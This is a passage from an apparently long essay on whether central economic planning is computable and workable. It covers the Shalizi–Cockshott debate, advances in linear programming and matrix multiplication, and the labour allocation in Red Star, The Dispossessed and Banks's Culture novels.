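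His argument is weakest where it extrapolates from the speed of a real program using a formula for the worst case. One commenter in the discussion under *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* estimated that a good desktop computer performs about 100 billion operations a second. At that speed, n^3.5 steps for 12 million variables would take nearly two million years, yet real programs needed only minutes. The problems people actually solve must therefore be far easier than the worst case, and we can't use the formula to predict how quickly they get harder as they grow.

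Another commenter, Keshav, had found slides from 2005 that reported solving a problem with a billion variables in 50 minutes on 1,280 processors. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) answered that this method works when a problem consists of loosely connected blocks that somebody has already identified. Finding such blocks in a whole economy would itself be a hard computation.

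### Adding up a plan and choosing one

The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had argued since around 1990 that planning was well within reach of computers. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), they estimated how long a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would take to work out the inputs for 10 million products. The standard method would take about 1.5 million years, and successive approximation would take three years. By also using the fact that most products have few direct inputs, they cut the time to 17 minutes.

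Suppose people want 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal. Each ton of steel uses up half a ton of coal, and each ton of coal uses up a tenth of a ton of steel. Making the 100 and the 50 takes another 5 tons of steel and 50 of coal, which raises the targets to 105 and 100. Meeting those targets takes more inputs still, so the next round raises them to 110 and 102.5. After a few more rounds, the figures settle at about 110.5 tons of steel and 105.3 of coal. Gosplan's planners usually adjusted only the direct suppliers' targets, in effect stopping after the first round.

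For 10 million products, a complete table of what goes into what has 100 trillion entries. Nearly all of them are zero, because each product directly uses only a tiny fraction of the others. If each product has about a hundred direct inputs, a program that skips the zeros does only a hundred-thousandth of the work in each round. The same arithmetic can add up the hours of labour that go into each product, directly and through its inputs. This was Cottrell and Cockshott's main aim, because they proposed to plan in labour time.

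Cockshott joined the discussion in 2012, saying that Shalizi had made a serious error. He pointed to an algorithm he had published in 1990, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of products. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a program that starts with a target for each product and a limited stock of materials and equipment. It moves stocks from industries that are ahead of their targets to those that are furthest behind, and repeats this until the plan stops improving much. The first version tended to leave some stocks unused, so Cockshott made it aim too high in the early rounds. On a computer that did less than a million operations a second, the program balanced a made-up economy of 3,705 industries in a little over five minutes.

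Shalizi replied that this is a different and much easier problem. Cockshott assumes somebody has already decided how much of everything people should get, and that there is only one way to make each product. The plywood problem was difficult because all eight machines could peel the same wood.

A planner can't always choose the most efficient method for each factory separately. One way of making boots may use more leather and another more labour, like Mises's goods P and Q. The better method depends on how scarce leather is compared with labour, which depends on what all the other factories are doing. If there are two methods for each of 10 million products, there are 2^10,000,000 possible combinations. Linear programming doesn't have to try them all, but it has to repeat something like Cockshott's adding-up many times. Shalizi called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that the adding-up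 was the hard part.

He is a little unfair to the 1990 algorithm, which allocates limited stocks rather than assuming there will be enough. But his main objection is correct, because Cockshott's paper takes the targets as given and, as a footnote confirms, allows only one technology for each product. Shalizi repeats the objection in a notebook, *Planned Economies* (2021, updated April 2025), though he admits that he is judging Cockshott and Cottrell by their papers and hasn't read their book.

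Cockshott was right that skipping the zeros saves an enormous amount of work, and this helps with the harder problem too. PDLP, a linear programming solver that Google researchers introduced in 2021, repeatedly works through a sparse table, adjusting the quantities and the shadow prices in turn. Each round takes little computing, but some problems need a very large number of rounds.

### Faster algorithms since 2012

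The guarantees have also improved a great deal. Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, found a method whose running time, apart from some slowly growing factors, is

n^ω + n^(2.5 − α/2) + n^(2 + 1/6)

The numbers ω and α describe how quickly a computer can multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and ω is the lowest exponent that any method can approach. For long thin matrices, with n rows but only n^α columns, α measures how wide they can be before multiplying them takes noticeably more than n² steps.

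For a large problem, the term with the highest exponent accounts for nearly all the time. In 2018 the best known values were about 2.37 for ω and 0.31 for α, which made the three exponents about 2.37, 2.35 and 2.17. Raising 1,000 to the highest of these gives about 13 million, so Shalizi's estimate had already fallen from a thousand years to five months.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a second OpenAI proof, from November, which puts ω at exactly 9/4 and comes with a formalization in the proof-checking language Lean. With the old value of α, the second term would then have dominated, and the five months would have fallen to about four. But *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) extended OpenAI's October argument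 and proved that α is at least 1/2. That lowers the second exponent to 2.25, equal to the first, and no other term dominates.

| Running time grows like | A problem 1,000 times larger takes | One second becomes |
|---|---|---|
| n^3.5 (Shalizi's figure, 2012) | 30 billion times as long | 1,000 years |
| n^2.37 (Cohen and colleagues, 2018) | 13 million times as long | 5 months |
| n^2.25 (the same method, late 2026) | 5.6 million times as long | 65 days |

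Gosplan could wait 65 days for an annual plan, but that figure assumes the new method could solve the original problem, with 12 million variables, in one second, which it almost certainly couldn't. These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. For a matrix with 12 billion rows and columns, n^2.25 is about 36 million times smaller than n³. If the fast method's constant is more than 36 million times the school method's, the school method is still quicker. Maier says the result won't change practical computing.

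OpenAI's October proof did not provide a procedure that anyone could run. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one and is among the seven follow-up works listed in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026).

Storage is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues' method stores a matrix with a row and a column for every variable. For 12 billion variables, this matrix has more than 10^20 entries, which would fill over a billion one-terabyte drives. Its entries are generally nonzero even when most entries in the original table are zero, so the trick that saved Cottrell and Cockshott so much time doesn't work here.

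The November proof also rules out any exponent below 9/4 for matrix multiplication, so this method can't get below n^2.25. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, in which case the third term would have dominated and the 65 days would have become 37. Somebody may still find a way to solve linear programs that doesn't depend on matrix multiplication.

The new exponent weakens one argument for markets. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that people trading in pairs can get close to equilibrium prices in about n² steps. A market a thousand times larger would then take a million times as long to settle. A central planner would take 30 billion times as long with the 2012 exponent but 5.6 million times as long with the new one, so in theory the market has lost most of its advantage. The comparison is rough, since Axtell's traders only exchange goods and don't have to decide how to produce them.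 They may also settle on different prices depending on the order in which they trade.

### What faster computing leaves undecided

Someone has to give the computer an objective function before it can start. A firm can use profit, but a whole economy can't, because profit is a claim on goods that somebody else produces. The planners therefore have to weigh every product against all the others themselves. A citizen who spent one second on each of Nove's 12 million products would need 139 days without sleep, more than twice the computer's 65 days, and that doesn't include choosing between locations such as Smolensk and Moscow.

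If citizens voted on a summary instead, such as a tenth more children's clothing, officials would still have to choose between mittens and school shoes, and between one town and another. These choices affect who gets what, so the officials would be making political decisions that look technical. Shalizi points out that a dictator would have the same problem, since one person can't have an opinion about 12 million products either. He doesn't think markets solve it, because they give more weight to the whims of the rich than to the needs of the poor.

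Jed Harris, another commenter, suggested giving everyone the same income and letting them spend it as they like. In a similar scheme proposed by Cottrell and Cockshott, workers receive certificates for the hours they work, which they can spend on consumer goods but can't lend or invest. What shoppers will pay then guides how much labour goes into each kind of good, while voters decide how much to set aside for investment and public services. This is a reasonable way to set weights for consumer goods such as coats and shoes, though Shalizi can't see how exchanging tokens for goods differs from a market. Voters would still have to decide how much a public service such as a hospital is worth relative to those goods.

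Planners would still need honest data, because faster computing doesn't correct false reports. Cottrell and Cockshott proposed a national network of cheap personal computers, with a spreadsheet in every enterprise describing how it makes things, but each spreadsheet would be only as accurate as the figures the manager entered. In the discussion of Shalizi's essay, one commenter proposed putting cameras on the factory floor and having the machines transmit data on their condition. That might have exposed the viscose managers who wrecked their own equipment, but it would be less effective at showing what a factory could produce if its managers tried harder.

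David Childers, then training as an economist, recommended mechanism design, the study of rules that give people an incentive to tell the truth. Under such rules, the planner has to reward people for revealing what they know and can no longer choose the plan that would be best if everyone were honest. Markets have a similar problem. Childers cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that when a buyer and a seller don't know what the goods are worth to each other, no rules for voluntary trade can guarantee that they make every deal that would benefit both.

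Fixed costs, which undermine Kantorovich's proof that the right prices exist, also make the best plan much harder to calculate. The solution to a linear program might include three tenths of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, but the planner has to choose between a whole flight and none. Forty such decisions have about a trillion possible combinations, and every ten more multiply that number by about a thousand. If the planner has to check every combination, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only 50 decisions instead of 40. Programs often find good answers without checking every combination, but no known method does so reliably for all such problems.

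The planners in Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *2312* use quantum computers, but Shalizi notes that these don't give a general exponential speed-up. For a blind search, a quantum computer needs about the square root of the usual number of steps. If both machines did each step equally fast, it could handle 80 decisions in the time an ordinary computer takes for 40, but a country has many more than 80 flights, steel mills and railway lines to decide about. Any computer must also write out the answer, which takes at least 12 billion steps for 12 billion variables.

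Finally, people may dislike a plan they voted for, even if the factories carried it out perfectly, because they were guessing what they would want. They need a way to tell producers, and producers need a reason to respond. Prices can do this, and so can unsold stock. Several commenters added that the list of 12 million products leaves out everything not yet invented. One gave the example of a planner who has just built factories for vacuum-tube radios when someone invents the transistor. With no competitors, the planner might well keep making the old radios for a few more years.

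Most of the weights wouldn't matter if an economy could produce enough of everything to satisfy people, who can only eat so many beets and wear so many coats. The shadow prices would all fall to zero, and everyone could take what they liked. The planner would still have to work out the inputs for a known list of wants, which is close to what Cockshott's algorithm does. Shalizi finds nothing contradictory in this, but he thinks it would require either complete automation, to the point of artificial intelligence, or people who volunteer to do the work.

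## Assigning work on Anarres in The Dispossessed

Volunteers do all the work on the Mars of Alexander Bogdanov's *Red Star* (1908), and a statistical office tells them where there is a shortage. Bogdanov founded the Bolsheviks with Lenin and published the novel shortly before the group expelled him. His narrator, a visitor from Earth, is touring a machine factory when a guide shows him a small building where white signs on black walls list labor surpluses and shortages in man-hours a day. Machine-building has a surplus of 968,757 hours. The clothing industry is short of 392,685, including more than 21,000 for people who can repair special machines. Footwear is short of 79,360, and the Institute of Statistics, which compiles the figures, is short of 3,078.

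The figures change every hour. The Institute has agencies everywhere that record what goes into and out of the stockpiles, how productive each enterprise is, and how many people work there. From this it calculates how much the Martians need to make and how many hours that will take. It then posts the difference between those hours and the hours people are already working in every workplace. Some workers see this and switch trades, which shrinks the next hour's figures and gives fewer people a reason to switch.

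This is a feedback loop, as Lange said the market was. *Bogdanov, Alexander. Red Star* (2016), a post on a blog about economics in science fiction, says the scene anticipates both Bogdanov's later "universal organization science" and cybernetics. Lange complained that markets overshoot, and Mars would too if too many people turned up to sew before the signs changed. But the Institute counts people when they announce that they want to move, and they move fairly slowly. At two Martian hours of work a day (about five of ours), clothing needs roughly 196,000 more workers. Several thousand people change jobs each hour. If 4,000 do so and all choose clothing, the gap will close in about five Martian days, which leaves plenty of time to update the signs before too many people volunteer.

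Bellamy's administration attracted volunteers with shorter hours, but the Martian signs offer no reward. Menni, the narrator's host, says that somebody about equally suited to two trades can choose the one with the greater shortage. This works if enough people are in that position, but it might not supply enough drain cleaners if hardly anyone is torn between that job and another. Menni says that work is "a natural need for the mature member of our society", which explains why Martians work, but not why any of them would choose to clean drains.

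They are also free to ignore the signs. One man at the factory so enjoys operating a giant hammer that he does it all day, although machine-building already has too many workers. When the narrator asks whether he should cut down, Menni laughs and says, "The statistics oblige no one to do that." The Institute's "instructions", as Monthly Review calls them, are closer to advice.

Goods are free as well, and the narrator expects this to make the statistics unreliable. Menni replies that one person's sudden appetite for new suits makes no difference in a population of billions. He is right if people's whims are independent. If each person's demand typically varies by as much as its average, the total for a billion people varies by only about 0.003 percent. Changes that affect everyone at once, such as a cold winter or a fashion for hats, don't cancel out. The Institute therefore adds a margin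 to its targets, of up to 5 percent for vital goods. If clothing really needs 10 million hours a day, the target is 10.5 million, and a posted shortage of 392,685 hours still leaves enough clothes for everyone.

Menni considers this reserve of labour the main strength of the system. Two hundred years earlier, the Martians could barely meet their needs. They had a compulsory working day, and people couldn't always work in the trades they had trained for. The Martians dropped the obligation only when every industry had a surplus.

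### Divlab and PDC

The anarchists in Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) live on Anarres, a dry moon with few plants or animals. They are followers of a revolutionary named Odo, and their ancestors left the rich planet Urras to settle the moon about 170 years before the story. They have no government, money or private property, and they didn't wait for a surplus before letting anyone take food and clothes from the common stores, whether or not they work.

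Self-governing groups called syndicates do most of the work, and Production and Distribution Coordination, or PDC, coordinates them. Its members are volunteers chosen by lot, who train for a year, serve for four and then leave. Anyone may attend its meetings, and members of a syndicate with an interest in the matter may vote. The novel's hero, the physicist Shevek, tells people on Urras that PDC's members "do not govern persons; they administer production."

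*Le Guin, Ursula. The Dispossessed*, a post on the same blog, pieces together how this might work. Local committees presumably tell PDC what their districts need, and PDC decides how to share out scarce materials, perhaps by computer. The post compares this to Gosplan's methods. Le Guin doesn't explain how PDC weighs one use of iron against another without prices, which is the question Mises raised.

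Le Guin says much more about labour. Divlab, the Division of Labour office, keeps computer files on every job in progress, every vacancy, every person looking for work, and how urgent each job is. In normal years, Divlab had little to decide. Shevek's partner, Takver, a biologist, remembers that people used to find work where they wanted to live, join a syndicate or start one, and then register with Divlab. Divlab mostly gave postings to people who preferred a general labour pool. Anyone who wanted a change could go to a Divlab office and ask what was available.

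The Anarresti share unpleasant work, such as maintaining drains, rather than leaving it to people who like it. One day in ten, a local committee may ask anyone to take a turn. Postings to dangerous places, such as the mercury mines, normally last only half a year, so at any time many of the miners are still learning the job. Shevek admits that this is inefficient.

### A request during the drought

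Then a long drought brings Anarres close to famine, and Divlab starts filling emergency jobs. Shevek returns to the capital, Abbenay, after sixty days of farm work and finds that Takver left four days earlier with their baby. Divlab has posted her to a marine laboratory at Rolny, in the far north-east, where she will look for edible seaweed. The next morning Shevek loses his place at the physics institute. He goes to Divlab and asks for a job near Takver.

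Lists of vacancies cover the walls of the crowded hall. The clerk is sympathetic, and shows Shevek in an atlas that Rolny is on a sandy peninsula, separated from the next town on the coast by a thousand kilometres of marsh. The nearest mountain villages haven't asked for emergency workers, but she says he could go there anyway. Shevek asks whether the laboratory in Rolny needs a porter, a statistician or someone to feed the fish. Within five minutes, she finds out that Rolny has just filled its emergency posts and has all the staff it needs.

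According to SuperSummary, a study guide, Shevek goes instead to the Dust, a region in the south-west. He and Takver spend four years apart. They can't write often, because letters use labour and materials, and people disapprove of sending them.

As far as the reader can tell, the clerk's answer is correct, but it depends on what Divlab was trying to achieve when it drew up the lists. Divlab prefers to keep couples together, but in an emergency nobody expects it to "remake whole lists and reprogram computers" to do so. Divlab could defend this on technical grounds. Linear programming handles matching single people to jobs well, but the problem can become much harder when couples must be placed in the same town, because the planner then faces indivisible choices, like Shalizi's whole flights.

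The Anarresti don't give this excuse, however. They grow up believing that society needs to share out the work, and that a partnership is "a personal matter" that has to fit around it. They have decided that keeping partners together matters very little during the drought, and at the counter Shevek is told only that Rolny is full.

The decision would have been easier if Anarres had kept a reserve like the Martians'. Rolny could have taken on a fish feeder it didn't need if Anarres had had food to spare.

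### Power without an office

Takver could have refused to go. Shevek says so to a neighbour who thinks Divlab separates couples on purpose, and when he and Takver meet again she says she should have refused, famine or no famine. People on Anarres rarely do. "We fear our neighbor's opinion more than we respect our own freedom of choice," Shevek concludes. (Banks's Culture also relies on manners instead of laws, but has far more to share.)

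Takver's neighbours disapprove of her even after she accepts a posting. At Rolny, the other women criticise her for continuing to breastfeed her daughter, and colleagues want her to leave the child in the nursery all day. They accuse her of treating the girl as property and of not doing her best in the crisis, and they replace her when they find somebody who fits in better.

Bogdanov's Martian signs put much less pressure on people because they don't name anyone. If the clothing industry is short of 196,000 workers, no particular machine-builder is at fault for not moving there. Takver's posting was addressed to her, so everyone would have known if she had refused to help fight the famine. Divlab's lists of vacancies are more like the Martian signs, and Takver later finds a better job, at a hospital, on one of those lists.

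Sabul, the senior physicist in the capital, Abbenay, has no right to give anyone orders. But *Embodied Anarchy in Ursula K. Le Guin's The Dispossessed* (Jaeckle, 2009) describes how he has a great deal of control over which physics books are published, what is sent to Urras, and who gets a posting to teach physics in Abbenay. To publish an early book, Shevek has to pretend that Sabul co-wrote it.

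When Sabul dismisses him, Shevek asks whether the ships from Urras have brought any reviews or letters about the book. Sabul says no, and Shevek has only his word for it. Sabul also suggests that work other physicists don't value has no function. He adds that the institute has had to let five people go, and that he defended Shevek at the meeting but was only one member among many. Another colleague says that he spoke up for Shevek too, and Shevek is certain he is lying. Because the meeting made the decision, Shevek can't hold any one person responsible for it.

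Sabul hasn't recommended Shevek for a teaching post elsewhere either, saying there are none. Divlab can offer only jobs somebody has registered, so Sabul can end Shevek's career in physics without interfering with its computers.

PDC's rules don't help, because they stop people from keeping a seat on PDC, and Sabul doesn't need one. The rules may not fully protect PDC itself, either. Shevek's friend Bedap points out that some people stay on after their four years. Shevek answers that they are only advisers, without a vote. Bedap replies that votes aren't important because there are people behind the scenes, and Shevek calls this paranoia. Bedap could be right even if there is no conspiracy, because somebody picked by lot, with a year's training, will often do what an adviser with twenty years' experience suggests.

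The American feminist Jo Freeman had described a similar problem in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s about the women's liberation movement. Many groups in the movement rejected leaders and formal rules. Freeman argued that they acquired leaders anyway, usually a circle of friends who talked between meetings. Since these leaders held no official position, the other members couldn't remove them.

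Freeman wanted groups to assign specific tasks to specific people, hold them accountable to the group, and rotate the tasks. She also wanted everyone to have the group's information and equal access to its resources. PDC meets these standards fairly well, but Sabul's institute doesn't. When Shevek first arrives, Sabul tells him to learn the main language of Urras and keep it secret, and Shevek can't easily publish without him. Freeman recognised that groups with formal rules can have informal elites too, so Anarres doesn't contradict her, but it suggests that good rules in one organisation give little protection against someone like Sabul in another.

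### What the computer adds

Another of Shevek's friends, Tirin, wrote a satirical play that caused an outcry. When he later qualified as a mathematics instructor and asked Divlab for a posting, it sent him to repair roads. He protested that this was an error, but "the Divlab computers repeated it", so he went. He ended up in an asylum.

Running the same program on the same records tests only the arithmetic. The computers would have given the same answer twice whether the roads really needed Tirin more than any school did, somebody had put a damaging remark in his file, or a clerk had typed the wrong code. To find out which it was, Tirin would have needed to see his file and learn where Divlab had sent other new mathematics instructors, but nobody seems to have checked. If most of those instructors were repairing roads, he was probably just unlucky, but if he was the only one, he had good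 reason to be suspicious.

If Tirin's neighbours had told him to mend roads because they hated his play, everyone would have recognised it as a punishment, which an anarchist society isn't supposed to impose. Tirin could have argued with them, and others might have taken his side. A posting from Divlab looks like the result of a calculation about roads and teachers. If it was a punishment, the computer's involvement hid that, perhaps even from the clerk who issued the posting. A friend of Tirin's suspects that it was, but the novel doesn't prove it.

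Shevek has the opposite experience in the Dust, where part of his work is to decide who eats at a mill. His lists give full rations to people who can work full time, three-quarters to part-time workers and half to the sick. He gets a full ration because he works long hours. Eventually he quits, and someone else takes over, since there is "always somebody willing to make lists".

A computer could easily have applied this rule and would never have stopped. Shevek's resignation showed that a person who had to apply the rule found it intolerable, though it didn't feed the sick. When a machine makes the list, people lose that warning unless somebody else is watching.

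Still, Divlab treats people more impartially than Sabul would. Everyone queues at the same counter, and the clerk searches the whole planet's vacancies for a stranger as readily as for a friend. Without such a system, people would depend more on their connections, as the Soviet factories in *Red Plenty* depend on the fixer Chekuskin.

The first settlers on Anarres wanted a decentralised society, but decided that a nervous system needs "at least a ganglion, and preferably a brain." They put the computers that manage labour and goods in Abbenay, and knew from the start that this "unavoidable centralization was a lasting threat, to be countered by lasting vigilance."

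Choosing PDC's members by lot and limiting their terms would make it hard for anyone to take control of the central administration, as Wei had secretly done with UniComp in Levin's novel. Open meetings let people challenge a policy, such as how many workers to put on the roads. But Tirin was complaining about a single posting, and an open meeting on road policy wouldn't have told him why Divlab had chosen him.

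### Whether Anarres still works

Urbanowicz (1978), in *Personal and Political in The Dispossessed*, calls Divlab a "computerized hiring hall" and defends the novel as a thoroughly anarchist book. Urbanowicz concedes that the administrative syndicates have become bureaucracies and kept powers they gained in past emergencies. But anarchists already expected free institutions to decay. Peter Kropotkin, one of their main theorists, had described this happening to the medieval guilds. On this view, decay doesn't refute anarchism, because a free society always has to resist it.

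The blog post on *The Dispossessed* agrees that the novel argues for anarchism, and calls any other reading a serious mistake. But it also describes PDC as the closest thing Anarres has to a government, and says the safeguards against it are mainly cultural. If so, those safeguards are weak where people fear their neighbours, because they depend on someone being willing to object.

Jaeckle is more troubled by the drought. Shevek believes society may demand sacrifice, but never moral compromise. Jaeckle answers that in an ideal anarchy nobody makes demands, and that in a famine somebody has to compromise. If Shevek won't write the ration list, another person must, or the system breaks down. A train driver tells Shevek about a colleague who was taking grain to 800 people when a starving crowd blocked the track. The colleague drove the train into the crowd and killed two or so people. The driver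 who tells the story can't decide whether this was right, and Jaeckle finds no answer in the novel. Jaeckle still thinks Anarres is better than any other society in the book.

A government or a market would also have had to choose who went hungry, so this is a weak argument for preferring either. Jaeckle suspects that the novel will seem more remote as prosperity spreads, because so much of the trouble on Anarres comes from scarcity. More food would have helped at Rolny and the mill, but it would have done less about Sabul, who was taking credit for other people's physics before the drought, or about the people who hated Tirin's play.

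Shevek eventually gets round Sabul by starting his own syndicate, with Takver's encouragement, to print his work and talk to physicists on Urras by radio. Any syndicate may requisition the materials it needs, and PDC can advise this one to stop but can't forbid it. Urbanowicz counts this in the society's favour. Other people's hostility is harder to get round. Children and adults at his daughter's dormitory shun her because of what he is doing, and he has to push through an angry crowd to board a freighter to Urras. When he comes home, another angry crowd is waiting at the port, though many of his supporters are there too, and the novel ends before he meets them.

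## The Culture's economy without money

The Culture, an interstellar society in the novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012, has almost no shortages, unlike Anarres, where nearly everything is scarce. Its people, about thirty trillion of them, don't have to work, and anyone can get a house, a meal or a cruise to another star by asking for it. They have no money, and one of their sayings is that money implies poverty.

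### How people get things

In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks explains that most people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and spin to produce gravity. An artificial intelligence at each Orbital's centre, often one of the superintelligent machines called Minds, runs the transport and manufacturing. The factories are underground, in the hollows beneath the mountains. Other people live on starships, each with its own Mind. The largest carry millions of people and can make anything the Culture can make anywhere.

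Banks calculates that the matter in one planet like Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface and room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, more than twice the Culture's population. In practice the builders use comets, asteroids and dust. Banks offers no similar argument for energy. His starships run on the Energy Grid, which he cheerfully admits he made up and can't explain.

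The plenty also depends on the custom that each person gives birth to one child, which is possible because everyone can change sex. This keeps population growth slow. If each person had two children, the population would double every generation. After forty generations, housing everybody would take the matter of about 440 billion Earths, more than most estimates of the number of stars in the galaxy.

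Nobody has to do the factory work because machines too simple to be conscious can do it. The Minds think of a factory's computer as a glorified calculator. Some processes need intelligent supervision, which people and conscious machines do for fun, and the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match how much they want to do. Bogdanov's Martian statisticians have to find enough volunteers, but the Culture's factories need so little human labor that its planner has to provide enough work for everyone who wants it.

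In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a man who usually catalogues alien religions spends some of his time wiping tables. He explains that his research never ends, but "when you clean a table you clean a table". Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, compares this to Marx's hope that people might hunt in the morning and criticise after dinner. The Culture could manage without this man's work, as Vonnegut's America could manage without its road-menders. The road-menders despise their jobs, which are what is left after the engineers have taken the work that matters, whereas this man chose to wipe tables and hardly anyone he knows does more necessary work.

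### Banks's case for planning

In the same essay, Banks defends a conviction he calls profoundly unfashionable, that a planned economy can be more productive and morally better than a market. He thinks a market works like evolution, by trying everything and keeping whatever succeeds, and that intelligence can do better because it can choose a distant goal and work towards it. He writes that the market "merely shines" while planning "lases", meaning that planning concentrates effort in one direction as a laser concentrates light.

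Banks's moral complaint is that a market can't distinguish unused material from suffering people. If a baker has ten loaves left at closing time, everyone may have eaten, or the hungry may have no money, but the sales figures are the same. This is a real defect, but a government could reduce it by giving people money, as Heinlein's fictional government does every month. Banks says, without offering evidence, that changes drastic enough to cure the problem would probably cripple the market's efficiency.

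The comparison with evolution is weaker, because it overlooks the planning that individuals do within a market. Mutations are random, but somebody who opens a shoe factory has usually thought about who will buy the shoes. Hayek wrote in 1945 that the dispute was about whether one authority should plan or many people should plan separately, not about whether to plan at all. Banks could answer that many sensible plans can have a result nobody planned, as when a hundred fishing companies each increase their catch and together empty the sea. But if a single authority overestimates how many fish there are, all hundred companies make the same mistake. Banks wants his planners to leave some room for chance and says that how much to leave would be one of their most important decisions, but he doesn't suggest how they would make it.

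Banks thinks real planned economies failed because they lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in choosing the goals and designing the plans. This might have given Gosplan better goals, but factory managers would still have had a reason to lie about their machines.

In the Culture, anyone may propose a vote on anything at any time, and everyone affected by the result may take part. If each of an Orbital's 50 billion people proposed one vote in a life of four hundred years, there would be about 340,000 votes every day. People could not decide together how many coats and shoes to make, and they don't need to, since anyone who wants a coat can have one. Banks's examples of votes on a starship concern things that people have to share, such as the amount of parkland, or whether to make a detour to watch a supernova.

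Banks adds that the Culture "has gone beyond even that", meaning beyond planning, to an economy so much a part of society that it hardly deserves a separate definition. So even within the fiction, the Culture's success is poor support for his argument that planners can direct resources better than a market. Banks gives the Culture so much of everything that how well it directs resources rarely matters.

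### What abundance removes

If there is more iron than anyone can use, Mises's accountant can approve both the railway and the ploughs. He still has no way to calculate which use is more valuable, but he doesn't need one, and a planner much less intelligent than a Mind wouldn't either.

The planner still has to find out what people want and work out what it takes to make it. The first task is easy because everyone carries a terminal for placing orders. The second is easier than it was for Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, partly because machines, not managers, run the factories. Banks made these machines simple so that nobody would be exploited, but simple machines also have no reason to understate what they can produce.

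The Culture's geography also helps. Banks argues that a space habitat has to be almost self-sufficient, so distant governments will find it hard to control. He sums up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". Self-sufficiency also greatly reduces the computing needed, because Orbitals, unlike the regions of a real country, hardly need to trade with one another. If the whole Culture lived on 600 full Orbitals, a single plan for all of them would, by the formula Shalizi used in 2012, take about five billion times as long to compute as a plan for one. With separate plans, all the Orbitals can compute theirs at the same time.

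In the Culture, public opinion helps to ration some resources. Banks's characters dislike waste, though what counts as waste is a matter of opinion. Most of them disapprove of anyone who wants a private starship, and they would consider it delinquent to take a planet apart to build Orbitals, although they could.

Wants might also grow as fast as production. A reader commenting on *On Iain M. Banks*, a blog post by the philosopher Joseph Heath, argues that scarcity is a matter of degree, because people who have enough food start to want the right food and will still work to get it. Banks avoids this problem by making his people's tastes fairly stable. They build things to last, and a family may hand down an aircraft through several generations. People with the same factories but less stable tastes might never feel rich.

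### What stays scarce

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Hamin, an official of a brutal empire, asks Gurgeh, a visitor from the Culture, whether he could have his own planet there. Gurgeh supposes Hamin could land on an empty one, but asks how he would stop other people from landing too. The Culture could easily spare the planet, but Hamin also wants the right to keep everyone else off it.

In *The State of the Art* (1991), a character called Li insists on being paid, so his ship makes him a flawless diamond the size of his fist. He soon loses interest and leaves it lying around. The diamond can't buy anything or impress anyone, because the ship could make a thousand more.

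Seats at a concert can still be scarce in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer named Ziller is about to premiere a new work on an Orbital with billions of inhabitants. Everyone can experience it through simulations so convincing that the designers have to add cues to remind people they aren't real, but thousands still want to attend in person, more than the stadium can hold. To get tickets, people invite others they can't stand to dinner and even agree to go camping with them. Some trade sexual favours, change their appearance or agree to pregnancies. The Mind that runs the Orbital is amused, and reports that people have gone beyond barter to something very like money.

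Barter works only if the person with the ticket wants what you have. Suppose Ann gets a ticket from Bo by promising him a favour, and Bo then passes the promise on to Cal in return for a week on Cal's boat. Ann's promise is now working as money, because Cal doesn't need to want anything from her as long as he can find somebody else who does.

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), Alan Jacobs concludes that desire brings scarcity back to a society that was supposed to have abolished it. He is right that seats at the premiere are scarce, but that doesn't show that the Mind is a bad planner. A work can have only one premiere, however much computing power the planner has, and even Mises thought that swapping consumer goods would work under socialism.

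The trade isn't entirely harmless, either. Everyone in the Culture is equally rich, but charming or good-looking people have more to offer for a ticket. A pregnancy is also a lot to give for a concert, even though nobody needs a ticket to survive and a buyer can always refuse.

Jacobs finds other shortages in *The Player of Games*. Gurgeh cheats to beat a girl who is hardly more than a child, because winning matters to him and only one player can win. He also wants a woman who isn't interested in him. A simulation could supply a copy of her, but he would know it was a copy. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, suggests that Banks removed the unnecessary tragedies to see what sorrow would be left.

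Reputation is harder to judge. In a 2010 email interview, Banks told Roberts (2014) that people in the Culture make art for their own satisfaction, not to prove their brilliance, because they know that almost any Mind could do it better. Gurgeh's cheating suggests that this modesty has limits. If a Mind could write better music than Ziller's, the crowd isn't competing for the best music available, so many of them must want to be able to say they were there.

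### Manners

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not speaking to an offender, not inviting them to parties, or publishing sarcastic anonymous articles about them. Withholding company works as a punishment because it is one of the few things factories can't make. A fine would be useless where nobody needs money, and theft makes little sense when the thief can get the same thing free and the victim can easily replace it.

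In the Culture, murderers get a slap-drone, a flying robot that follows them for life and makes sure they never kill again. Gurgeh explains that they also don't get invited to many parties. Damnjanović counts the Culture as a society without organised coercion, but Heath notes in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) that murderers get the drone whether they want it or not, so social disapproval isn't the only thing keeping order.

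People on Anarres enforce their customs in much the same way, and Takver suffers for it at Rolny. The Culture's abundance makes disapproval easier to bear, because someone whom a whole town has stopped inviting to dinner still has a house and food, and can move to another Orbital without having to ask for a job there. But the method is no fairer than on Anarres, since the victim of an anonymous article can't question its author and no court can rule that the neighbours are wrong.

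### What is left to compete for

Heath argues that a society's values once had to help it survive. A people under constant attack admired courage, and an industrial country prized punctuality. Societies with useful values grew richer or stronger, and others imitated or submitted to them. Once machines can produce everything regardless of what people believe, useful values no longer give a society this advantage. The values that win are then the ones that spread best, as a chain letter spreads by persuading people to copy it.

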